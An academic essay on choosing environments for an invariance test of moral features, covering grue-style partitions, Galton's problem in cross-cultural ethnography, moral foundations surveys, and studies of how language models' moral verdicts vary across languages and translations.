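If this is right, a genuine moral feature has something to track, whatever the customs of the people surveyed. But a definition of wrongness in terms of mass and charge would be very long, so by Lewis's original measure wrongness would be a weak reference magnet. Van Roojen avoids this problem by making naturalness relative to a field of inquiry. A species can be a natural category in biology although particle physicists have no use for it. We would then need to know which properties are natural in ethics, and people who disagree about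 harm and custom are likely to disagree about that too.

Even if wrongness is natural, that wouldn't make region a better partition than decade. Charge is as natural as a property can be, but a physicist can't infer from this whether to compare results between countries or between years. Wrongness does provide one natural-looking partition, with wrong acts in one environment and all other acts in the other. But we would already have to know which acts are wrong to use it. And the more closely people's judgements follow wrongness, the more this partition resembles sorting acts by the judgement itself, which makes nearly every feature fail the invariance test.

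It is also unclear how anyone would discover that a moral property was natural. A word can refer to the most natural candidate even if no speaker can tell which candidate that is, so reference magnets might explain why the two planets disagree without helping either to settle the dispute. Physicists count charge as natural because it appears in laws that hold in a huge range of conditions. If the evidence that a moral property is natural is that its links to other things hold in a wide range of conditions, that evidence already consists of passing the invariance test under some partition. A researcher who then used the property's naturalness to justify the partition would be arguing in a circle.

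### Counting words

Simplicity, which looks more promising because it seems countable, depends on which predicates we start with. When Goodman reverses the definitions, he also reverses which predicate takes longer to define. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares a vocabulary based on "grue" and "bleen" to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would use F once to define multiplication, and then stop using F.

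The comparison shows how much the choice of language matters. If two languages can express the same things, then usually there is a fixed number c such that, for every hypothesis,

shortest description in one language ≤ shortest description in the other + c.

The c covers the dictionary needed to translate between the languages. This c hardly matters for long hypotheses, so Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the learning problem. The exception is a language that lacks some means of expression altogether. Newton's mechanics would look no simpler than the older astronomy of circles upon circles to someone who didn't know about differential equations and had to work from huge tables of solutions.

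A preference for short descriptions is of some use for partitions, because it rules out almost every one that someone could make up act by act. We can write any division of 10,000 acts into two environments as a string of 10,000 zeros and ones, and there are 2^10,000 such strings. Fewer than 2^9,990 descriptions are shorter than 9,990 binary digits, so in any language fixed beforehand, fewer than one division in a thousand has a description that short.

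But the partitions that have caused trouble all have short descriptions, such as "by region", "by decade" and "by whether harm matches the judgement". Northish takes only a sentence to define, and when descriptions are this short, the length of the dictionary can determine which is shorter. Aaronson, who doesn't claim to have solved the riddle, thinks grue goes "against the grain of the world" because of a fact about the world that no analysis of language alone will reveal.

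### What instruments can measure

Scorzato tries to bring in the world through measurement. The proposal builds on Peter Gärdenfors's 1990 suggestion that natural properties form *convex* regions in a space of qualities, meaning that everything between two points in a region also belongs to it. If two shades are green, for example, so is every shade between them. Scorzato requires convexity only of the margin of error in a single direct measurement, not of all good scientific concepts, since some of the most important ones, such as the wave function of a quark, can't be measured. A thermometer can show that a room is at 20°C, give or take a degree. It can't give a single reading whose margin of error includes temperatures around 20°C and around 30°C but none in between.

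Suppose someone first examines an emerald very close to t, using a clock and a colour meter that both have small margins of error. In ordinary terms, the result is a single block covering a range of greens and a range of times around t. In terms of grue and bleen, it splits into two pieces, because the stone is grue if the true time was before t and bleen if it was after. To make these one convex block, we would have to add possibilities that the instruments excluded or drop some that they allowed, and either change would make the result less accurate.

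A grue-speaker might claim to have an instrument that measures grue directly. Scorzato replies that such an instrument could be as precise as ours only if there were new physical laws and at least one new measurable quantity. A grue theory would still need the old quantities, because it also has to describe things that stay green through t. People can choose which words to treat as basic, but they have much less choice about what they can measure directly.

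This gives Scorzato a way to compare theories:

complexity of a theory = the length of its assumptions in its shortest equivalent formulation.

Two formulations are equivalent only if they have the same logical content and allow the same measurements with the same precision. We can rewrite any theory as Ξ = 0, but in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex margin of error, so the rewritten version isn't equivalent. When two theories are equally accurate, scientists should discard the more complex one, unless the difference in complexity is too small to be sure of.

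Scorzato's example from history involves a gerrymandered group of people. A satirical conspiracy theory holds that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters have to assume that people seldom lie, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could hide the exception by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and saying that Ξ-people seldom lie. But to use that term throughout science without losing accuracy, researchers would have to ask in every survey, whatever its subject, whether the respondent had ever lived in Bielefeld. "Ξ-people" is logically as good a term as "people", but nobody has the measurements needed to use it.

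The same reasoning counts against northish and southish. If a file contains an act's place but not the date when somebody first recorded it, we can tell that the act is northern but not whether it is northish. Even with complete records, northish requires two measurements where northern requires one. But region and decade each require only one, and the two accounts of how harm, custom and judgement are related are mirror images of equal length. Scorzato would keep both accounts, on the grounds that equally accurate and equally simple theories are all legitimate and that choosing among them isn't part of Goodman's riddle. Keeping both doesn't help a researcher who has to predict whether harm or custom will be the better guide in the next society.

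### Measuring a moral feature

The proposal also requires something that we can measure directly, and it isn't clear what that would be for a moral feature. Suppose participants rate how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 to 7. Scorzato can allow half of them to answer 1 and the other half 7, because repeated measurements can cluster around two values. Only a single measurement has to be convex, but one participant's answer might not be. If a story describes a surgeon operating on a patient and leaves out whether the patient agreed, a participant might say that the act is about a 1 if the patient agreed and about a 7 if not, and nothing in between.

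That answer has a gap, just like the measurement of grue near t. By Scorzato's standard, this participant is inferring wrongness from consent rather than measuring it directly, as we infer whether a stone is grue from its colour and a date. We would then directly measure things like consent and pain, and need a formula to derive wrongness from them. Such a formula would be a moral theory, and people who disagree about harm and custom would disagree about it.

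Moral intuitionists, who hold that people can simply see that some acts are wrong, could count wrongness among the things we measure directly. Scorzato's framework allows this, because each theory has to state what it takes to be directly measurable, and that assumption is accepted or rejected with the rest of the theory. But two good colour meters pointed at the same emerald agree to within a known margin, while two people considering the same act may rate its wrongness 1 and 7 on a seven-point scale. An intuitionist could widen the margin to cover both ratings, but the measurement would then allow every point on the scale and give no information about the act.

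For other features, the convexity requirement is too easy to meet. A participant can rate an act as "impure" to degree 5, give or take 1, and that range has no gap. Convexity would count against a grue-like version of impurity that changed its meaning at t, but it would leave impurity itself as acceptable as pain.

Scorzato tests the proposal against cases where scientists broadly agree about which theories to reject, and reports no counterexample so far. Ethics has fewer such cases. Scorzato also does not claim that the theories the proposal favours are likely to succeed in future, and regards the demand for such a guarantee as a return to Hume's problem of induction. The lack of a guarantee is easy to accept for emeralds, because everyone already expects the next one to be green. People who compare harm and custom have no such shared expectation, and they turned to the invariance test to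 get one.

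## Cultures as environments and the problem of shared history

Familiarity, naturalness and simplicity are properties of a partition considered by itself. A researcher can also choose a partition for the explanations it would rule out. Suppose harm predicts moral judgement equally well in two societies. If the two share a common ancestor, they may have inherited the same habit of judging. To rule out that explanation, we need societies with separate histories, even if sorting people by history is neither familiar nor simple.

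### Rival explanations

Varied evidence seems to support a hypothesis better than repetitive evidence, but it is hard to say what makes evidence varied. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result *robust* when scientists can detect it by several independent means. A standard example is Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules, which relied on several kinds of experiment giving nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Wimsatt's definition leaves open what "independent" means. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that the usual formal definitions of diverse evidence are unsatisfactory and that we should define it in terms of explanation instead.

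Paul Horwich had made a related proposal in 1982. In one reconstruction of it, evidence E₁ is more varied than evidence E₂ if

P(E₁ | R) < P(E₂ | R), for every rival explanation R.

So evidence is varied to the extent that rival hypotheses make it surprising. In Schupbach's version, researchers make their evidence more diverse when they use a method that can distinguish their hypothesis from a rival that earlier methods had not ruled out. This suggests that two environments are distinct, relative to a rival explanation, if that rival predicts a difference between them.

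Suppose we have found one society where people condemn harmful acts, and we think two explanations equally likely. The first is that people come to condemn harm wherever they live together. The second is that one ancient people happened to condemn it and their descendants inherited the habit, while any unrelated people has a 50% chance of sharing it. Finding the same pattern in a hundred other societies descended from that ancient people doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because we would be certain to find it under either one. If we find it in one unrelated people, the probability of the first explanation rises to 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 67%. If we find it in five peoples unrelated to the first society and to each other, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 1/32), or about 97%.

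The principle also helps with region and decade, which no statistic could separate. Harm passed the test across regions, but people may instead judge by custom and then see harm in whatever they have judged wrong. This rival explanation predicts a difference between the regions only if northerners and southerners differ in how readily they see harm in such acts, which researchers could investigate. If there is evidence that they do differ, harm's steady rate counts against the rival. If there isn't, the rival explains the steady rate just as well, and the two regions count as a single environment for this purpose.

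So the choice of environments isn't arbitrary for a given list of rivals, but somebody has to supply the list. In *Explanatory Rivals and the Ultimate Argument*, Dellsén remarks that philosophers have said very little about what makes hypotheses rivals, and proposes that rivals are, roughly, complete explanations of the same fact. Even with a good definition, the list may omit the true explanation. Bas van Fraassen raised this objection in 1989 against inferring the best explanation of the evidence, which may be only the best of a bad lot. Another doubt is that Horwich's approach, according to *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, justifies the preference for varied evidence only within a fairly narrow domain.

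We can't avoid omissions by listing every rival anyone could construct. That list would include "People condemn harm only on weekdays", which predicts a difference between weekdays and weekends, so even sorting acts by day of the week would count as a serious test. Deciding which rivals deserve testing takes background knowledge of the kind Norton relied on for gems. For comparisons between cultures, shared history clearly belongs on the list.

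### Galton's problem

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. Certain customs occurred together far more often than chance would explain, and Tylor concluded that societies tend to develop in the same order, from institutions based on the mother's line to those based on the father's. Eff (2001) recounts in *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?* that the statistician Francis Galton objected that cultures can also resemble each other because they have borrowed customs or inherited them from a common ancestor. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*.

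A standard formula gives an idea of how much it matters. If n societies fall into families of m related societies each, and the correlation between members of a family is ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent societies. Sixty societies in six families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about eleven.

The traditional remedy is to choose societies that are unlikely to be copies of one another. George Peter Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 "sampling provinces" of closely related cultures. Murdock and Douglas White then picked one well-documented culture from each province to form the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, published in 1969. Its 186 cultures range from the Mbuti hunter-gatherers of central Africa to the ancient Romans and the modern Russians.

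Eff tested how well this had worked. For each of 1,700 recorded variables, Eff calculated Moran's I, a kind of correlation that compares every culture with every other and gives more weight to closely related pairs:

I = (n / W) × Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here xᵢ is the variable's value in culture i, x̄ is its average over all n cultures, wᵢⱼ measures how close cultures i and j are, and W is the sum of these weights. If I is clearly positive, close cultures tend to have similar values. Eff measured closeness by geographic distance, to detect borrowing, and by language, to detect common descent. About 44% of the variables showed dependence by distance and 43% by language, compared with the roughly 10% that chance alone would produce.

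Nearly all the variables about adolescent initiation ceremonies showed both kinds of dependence, but only about one in ten of those about parents' acceptance and control of their children did. A sample of cultures can therefore be independent enough to study one question but not another.

### Adjusting for ancestry and distance

Researchers can also keep related societies in their data and adjust for the relationship. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited articles, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Only 42% of the development articles and 8% of the values articles adjusted for it in even one analysis.

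They then simulated data for 236 nations on two variables that had no effect on each other. Related nations had very similar values for both variables. The table shows how often different analyses led to false positives, meaning a relationship between the variables that didn't exist. Chance alone would produce a false positive 5% of the time.

| Adjustment | Nations alike because of distance | Nations alike because of ancestry |
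|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Grouping by continent | 35% | Little change |
| Grouping by language family | Over 50% | 32% |
| Degree of closeness for each pair of nations | 23% | Excess eliminated |

In the last row, the analysis used geographical distance for the first column and the family tree of languages for the second. The two rows above it partition nations into groups. Claessens and colleagues explain that grouping isn't enough because nations within the same group are still related. This is awkward for the invariance test, which treats two cases as belonging either to the same environment or to different ones, because shared history comes in degrees. Shared history also doesn't always match geographical distance. Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have a common Polynesian ancestry.

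Adjusting properly can change the results. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations between national characteristics, six were compatible with no relationship. They tested only simple versions of each claim, so they don't regard the original claims as refuted.

In a commentary on this work, Akaliyski argued against adjusting by default and described causal arrangements where the adjustment itself could bias the result. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) also argues against a single remedy, separating confounding in general, Galton's problem as a special case of confounding, and dependence that is only a statistical nuisance. Its simulations show that adjusting by default can remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce bias, so the paper advises researchers to start from a causal model of the process they are studying.

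In *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations*, Claessens and colleagues reply that Akaliyski misinterprets their argument in places and overstates the dangers, but they accept that the right adjustment depends on the process that generated the data. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, they report that adjusting for distance worked best when traits had spread between neighbours, and adjusting for language worked best when they had descended along with languages.

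Both sides, then, need to know how a trait spread, which is often unclear for moral rules. Missionaries and colonial governments carried rules to peoples who were neither their neighbours nor their linguistic relatives, and adjusting for distance or language ancestry could easily miss this influence. Claessens and colleagues list colonial history among the connections their simulations left out.

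### Seven behaviours in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for moral rules that hold in every culture, using a sample meant to reduce Galton's problem. They tested *morality-as-cooperation*, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory, the mathematics of situations where the outcome depends on several parties' choices. They predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven morally good.

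Their evidence came from 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The societies form a random sample stratified by world region. For each one, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. A search for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and picked out 1,426 with relevant material. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded those separately. For each behaviour, the coders recorded whether a paragraph presented it as morally good or bad, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

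This produced 962 observations, and 961 of them were positive.

| Behaviour | Positive observations | Societies where observed |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) |

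The one negative observation came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

So many sources, published over three centuries, contain almost no contrary cases, which counts heavily against the view that moral rules vary without limit. But this is weaker than passing the invariance test, for several reasons.

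The figure of 961 is the number of observations, not societies. Coders found an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. The archive contained evidence for 264 of the 420 possible combinations of a society and a behaviour, and none for the other 156. Curry and colleagues reasonably reply that the lack of evidence may only mean that no ethnographer wrote about the subject, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to have more of the seven behaviours.

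The coding also recorded only whether people considered a behaviour good, not how many people held that view or how strongly. A society where 95% of people condemn theft and one where 55% do could both count as positive. The invariance condition would require the two percentages to be equal.

Curry and colleagues found no significant difference between the six regions in how often each behaviour appeared. But each region contributed only about ten societies. If 70% of the societies in a region hold some value, the share in a sample of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, so the test could miss fairly large differences. Curry and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample doesn't completely solve Galton's problem.

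All human societies also share a much older history, their evolutionary past, which no choice of societies can remove. Curry and colleagues explain the agreement partly by natural selection, which favoured people who were disposed to cooperate. If that is right, we should expect people everywhere to praise cooperation whether or not it is really good. With respect to this explanation, all human societies are therefore the same environment.

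### Broad categories

The result also depends on what counts as each behaviour. In the coders' instructions, "reciprocity" includes seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologize. "Group" includes going to war to defend one's group and keeping harmony within it. "Fairness" includes dividing things equally and dividing them according to effort.

A broad category can pass the invariance test when none of its parts does. Suppose people in one society approve of 90% of acts of revenge and 20% of acts of forgiveness, while people in another approve of 20% and 90%. Both features fail. But if we combine equal numbers of each under the name "reciprocity", people in both societies approve of 55% of the acts, and reciprocity passes. Merging environments had the same effect earlier.

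Other data cited by Curry and colleagues suggest that this could matter. One survey of ethnographic records found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, so approval of revenge by itself is far from universal. How widespread loyalty was depended on the group. It was at least moderate towards the local community in 77 of 83 cultures, towards the wider society in 60 of 84, and within the ethnic group in 45 of 86. These figures measure how loyal people were, which isn't quite the same as whether they thought loyalty good.

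Behaviours are easier to find in many societies when they are defined broadly, as Curry and colleagues acknowledge. They note that nearly every society had some kind of property rights, but that societies differed considerably in who could own what, and that narrower categories would have appeared less often. Fairness, by contrast, was defined narrowly and ended up by far the rarest of the seven behaviours. The two authors who coded the paragraphs counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder at first included sharing in general and found 148 cases that the authors had not.

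Breadth less clearly explains the lack of negative observations. A broader category gives people more to condemn, so a society that condemned revenge could have produced a negative observation for reciprocity. But a paragraph saying that people ought to forgive instead of taking revenge could also count as positive, since forgiveness is in the category too. For property, the instructions exclude some counterexamples because they describe not stealing "from your group at least". A people who condemned theft among themselves and admired raids on strangers would still count as respecting property.

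The best defence of the categories is that they come from game theory. Conditional cooperation, best known in the form of the strategy *tit for tat*, means helping those who help you and withholding help from those who don't. Revenge discourages cheating, and forgiveness allows cooperation to resume afterwards, so both are part of one solution to one problem. Nobody drew this category to make 60 societies agree, so it isn't gerrymandered like the split by whether harm matches the judgement.

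This is a good reason to study revenge and forgiveness together, but it shows only that they can serve the same purpose. Someone who feels obliged to avenge a brother and someone who feels obliged to forgive the killer disagree about what to do, even if both attitudes help to sustain cooperation. "Reciprocity" is too broad a feature to help us judge whether a particular act of revenge is wrong.

The theory also leaves room to reinterpret exceptions. According to Curry and colleagues, people consider a cooperative behaviour bad only when it conflicts with a larger form of cooperation. They therefore interpret the Chuuk case as one in which respect for displays of dominance outweighs respect for property. In a commentary published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would count as evidence against the theory, and mentions utilitarians who deny any special duty to relatives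 and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such cases in 60 societies and found none, so these views are probably outliers.

Bloom also objects that it isn't enough to show that people moralize cooperation, because they might moralize other things too, such as the treatment of the dead, sexual behaviour and hitting people. The invariance condition similarly requires comparing cases with a feature to cases without it. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the example of the ban on killing cows in India, and argue that moral rules often make everyone worse off. David Wong suggests that the concept of cooperation may be too broad and indeterminate to show which forms of it suit which conditions. Herbert Gintis, however, welcomes the results as support for similar work on the evolution of cooperation.

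In their reply, Curry and colleagues suggest that people may protect cows because they see them as family, as symbols of the group or as deserving gratitude. Such explanations are so easy to produce that it is hard to see what the theory excludes, though Curry and colleagues present them as hypotheses for further research.

Their answer about hitting is directly relevant to harm. They predict that harm isn't a basic moral category, because people condemn battery but approve of punishment and self-defence. If they are right, harm will fail the invariance test wherever societies differ in how much of their violence is punishment, and "uncooperative harm" may pass instead. Narrowing a feature like this could be a real discovery, but only if we can tell whether an act is uncooperative without first asking whether people disapprove of it.

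### Counting moral words

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the survey from 60 to 256 societies. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "birthright" for property, and measured how often these words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The differences in frequency between regions and between ways of making a living were statistically significant but small.

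The method is much cruder than human coding. It can't distinguish a paragraph that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it, so it doesn't test the main result of the earlier study. It also overcounts values. Among paragraphs that human coders had already read, the family list flagged 579 as about family values, although the coders had found only 138. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors were probably similar in the new societies, and therefore that the values are about as common there as in the original 60. This is plausible, but using the whole archive also removed the earlier sample's protection against Galton's problem.

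The passages that Alfano and colleagues checked by hand may be the most useful part of their study. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Others described admiration for theft among the Bedouin, Greek shepherds, the Pashtun and the Wogeo of Oceania. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between the seven values, with courage outweighing property in the cases of theft.

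The 60 societies could also look alike because ethnographers with similar training tend to notice the same virtues. Alfano and colleagues note that the archive contains descriptions of other people's morals, mostly in English, and not those people's own statements. These descriptions may depend partly on the observer. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, while another reported that they feel no moral obligation to return a gift. Picking one society from each culture area would not help with this problem, but comparing two observers of the same society would.

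### Asking people directly

Researchers who use questionnaires don't depend on an ethnographer's choice of words, but they need to know that their questions work the same way everywhere. Much of this research concerns *moral foundations theory*, which originally proposed five basic moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists test for *measurement invariance*, a requirement close to the invariance condition: people with the same underlying level of concern for, say, loyalty should give the same answers on average, whichever population they belong to. If they don't, a difference in scores between two countries may reflect how people interpret or respond to the questions rather than a difference in their moral concerns.

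The first questionnaire did badly on this test. Atari, Haidt and colleagues report in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) that other researchers had found the questionnaire's short form not invariant across 27 countries. Atari and colleagues developed a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations and split fairness into *equality*, meaning equal shares, and *proportionality*, meaning shares that match each person's contribution. The new version performed better, but the relations between the foundations still varied, and different foundations were influential in different populations.

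The instructions for coding the 60 societies put equal shares and shares according to effort in one category. If the two are separate concerns, as Atari and colleagues found, a society that insists on equality and one that insists on merit would both count as valuing fairness, even though they disagree about who should get what.

All of these questionnaires require people who can read. *Unearthing the Foundations* instead used pictures of moral violations to compare three small-scale populations (Hadza hunter-gatherers, Datoga pastoralists, and Iraqw farmers and herders) with participants from the United States. The five foundations didn't consistently appear as separate concerns. Hadza and Datoga participants were more sensitive than the Americans to violations of purity and less sensitive to violations of care.

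Care is the foundation closest to harm, so this is evidence against the idea that harm predicts judgement equally well everywhere, though it doesn't show that people in any of these groups are indifferent to harm. The first version of the paper presents the findings as a challenge to claims that the theory's structure is universal, while the later version makes only the weaker claim that they cast doubt on the consistency of the five-part model.

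The influence of intentions on moral judgment is a similar case. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* describes a test in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. The influence of intentions varied substantially, and in some cases they made no difference. Researchers had widely believed that people everywhere take an agent's reasons into account when judging an act, but most of the evidence came from large industrial societies. A researcher could have found the same pattern in dozens of industrial countries without discovering the variation elsewhere.

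### Regions, societies and groups within them

These studies compare units of very different sizes. A survey that treats Tanzania as one environment would combine the Hadza with people in Dar es Salaam. People within a nation aren't alike just because nations are compared, even if researchers have long compared them. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *The Moderating Role of Culture in the Generalizability of Psychological Phenomena*, warn that country-level measures of culture are "generally a poor choice".

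Sampling many countries doesn't guarantee variety either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues discuss a project that repeated 28 psychological studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries. About 39% of the participants were in the United States, and most of the rest also came from university subject pools or online work platforms. People with more formal education tend to be culturally closer to Americans, so the samples may have differed much less than one would expect from 36 countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recommend choosing populations by theory and testing a supposed universal in a few very different places. This recommendation applies the principle about rival explanations to the choice of samples.

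The size of the unit can change which features pass. Suppose four societies are the same size, each with as many elders as juniors, and we ask people whether it is wrong to disobey an elder. The table shows the share who say yes.

| | Elders | Juniors | Whole society | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A, first region | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Society B, first region | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
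| Society C, second region | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Society D, second region | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Disobedience passes if we compare regions, because the differences between societies A and B cancel out, but it fails if we compare all four societies. It passes again if we compare only C and D, although elders and juniors disagree sharply in both. An ethnographer who spoke only to elders would find the same 90% in all four societies.

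A feature that passes the invariance test across the smallest groups also passes across any larger units made from them, and the smaller units reveal disagreements that averages hide. But smaller units are usually more closely related, so dividing a region into ten societies, or a society into ten villages, adds environments without adding independent histories. Agreement among the smaller units is therefore poor evidence against shared ancestry.

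The principle about rivals helps with this problem, because different rival explanations require us to compare different units. To test shared ancestry, we need societies that separated long ago, but to test self-interest, we need people who gain from a rule and people who lose by it, and they may live in the same village. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment where one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared payment. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. A comparison between countries could have missed this difference if both kinds of player were equally common in each.

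Differences within a culture can also be larger than differences between cultures. Atari and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of Eastern and Western participants in which the differences were small enough that gaps by gender or political ideology might exceed them. However, the participants all answered in English on a Western academic website, so they may not have represented their regions well.

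Of the seven behaviours in the 60-society study, respect for superiors is the one that self-interest could most obviously explain instead. Elders and chiefs benefit from deference and are well placed to teach it, so they might praise it in every society whether or not their juniors agreed. Alfano and colleagues point out that the archive organizes its material by society and researchers can't use it to compare the moral values of the old and the young, men and women, or rich and poor.

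## Languages and datasets as environments for language models

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. It is easier to question than the societies in an old archive, because nobody can go back and ask their juniors what they thought. In an afternoon, a researcher can give a model the same dilemma in six languages, or dilemmas from a dozen datasets. If a feature of the dilemmas predicts the model's verdict equally well in every language and dataset, it passes the invariance test across these environments. As with cultures, the strength of this evidence depends on which rival explanations predicted a difference.

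### The same dilemmas in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, since revised to include models from 2026) compared the verdicts of 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with answers). MoralExceptQA and ETHICS came with judgements from English speakers, and CMoralEval with judgements from Chinese annotators. All three were machine-translated into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, people wrote and judged dilemmas separately in each language.

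The models' verdicts depended on the language. On the benchmarks of English origin, a model's verdict differed between English and Spanish about 18% of the time, and between English and Chinese 21% of the time. Verdicts in English also usually agreed best with the human judgements. On UniMoral, where 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

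On the Chinese benchmark, Russian scored highest, at 0.51, and English still beat Chinese. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that English does well wherever the judgements come from. But the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5 if both were equally common. The languages all scored near or below that level, so their order means little. The Hindi score on UniMoral is also hard to interpret. Giving the same answer to every question would score 0.33 on a balanced set, so the models may have had trouble with the task itself rather than with Hindi speakers' morals.

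The models' explanations seemed to vary less across languages than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model score how much each explanation from one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, received the most weight in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, received the most, with 38%. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes the verdicts much more than the moral abstractions behind them.

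This evidence is limited because it comes from one model's explanations, and a human expert checked only 40 of the scores, all for English or Hindi. The prompts also specified which kind of reasoning to use. For example, the Hindi prompt for the utilitarian part of ETHICS includes an instruction to decide by overall well-being. Similar instructions in six languages would produce similar explanations even if the model would otherwise have reasoned differently in each.

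### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually writes its reasoning in Chinese too. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two languages separately. They used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval. Nine models judged each dilemma in all four combinations of input and reasoning language, using English and Chinese.

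On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of people it condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. The language of the reasoning and the language of the story are therefore separate variables, and a researcher who sorts answers simply by "language" combines two different ways of dividing the data into environments.

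To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told models to act as native Chinese speakers, and the reasoning was about a quarter as long as in English. Either of these differences might make a model more lenient, apart from any effect of the language itself.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly considerations such as care and loyalty predicted each model's verdicts. The considerations ranked in much the same order in every combination of languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 means an identical order). They conclude that the models' priorities stay the same across languages and only the harshness of their verdicts changes.

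A feature that makes the same difference in every language has a weaker kind of stability than the invariance condition requires. Suppose a model condemns 60% of harmful acts and 30% of harmless ones when it reasons in English, and 50% and 20% when it reasons in Chinese. Harm makes a 30-point difference in both languages, but it fails the invariance test because the condemnation rates differ between them. For some purposes we may care about the constant difference, and then the invariance test is too strict.

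The stable order also has a rival explanation. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit dilemmas and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese ones. Both also helped rate the dilemmas' moral content and were among the nine models whose verdicts the researchers studied. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google Translate and again found that the reasoning language mattered about twice as much. The translator is therefore unlikely to explain that difference, but some models still both rated the dilemmas and judged them.

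### Whether a translation is a new environment

In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) asked whether moral content can survive machine translation. Human annotators had labelled about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter with the five concerns of moral foundations theory. A language model translated the posts into Polish for about $200, and each translation kept the label of its original.

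Skórski then trained simple classifiers to predict the labels and measured their AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For care in the Reddit posts, AUROC was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Across all combinations of topic and foundation, it typically fell by about 0.02 from English to Polish.

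This is good evidence that the translations are usable for training classifiers. It is also partly a result of the translator's instructions to keep hashtags such as #MeToo and Reddit abbreviations such as "NTA" (not the asshole) in English, so some of the clearest moral signals were identical in both versions.

The authority label showed the largest loss on the Reddit posts, and Skórski attributes this to a real cultural difference in how Poles express authority. But the loss isn't evidence about Polish morals, because no Polish speaker wrote any of these posts in Polish or labelled the Polish text. Skórski acknowledges that without new labels from Polish annotators, the study can't measure whether they would judge the posts differently.

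Whether a translated dataset counts as a new environment depends on the outcome being predicted. If the outcome is the human label, the researcher has copied it from the original post to the translation. Any feature of the original act, including a spurious one, then has exactly the same relation to the label in both languages. Splitting the data by language therefore can't reveal that such a feature is spurious, however many languages we add. It can only test whether a classifier still detects the feature after the words have changed.

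If the outcome is a model's own verdict, the model judges each version afresh, so the verdict isn't copied from one version to another. The translation is then a new environment in one respect, because a feature that predicts the verdict only through certain English words has a real chance of failing there.

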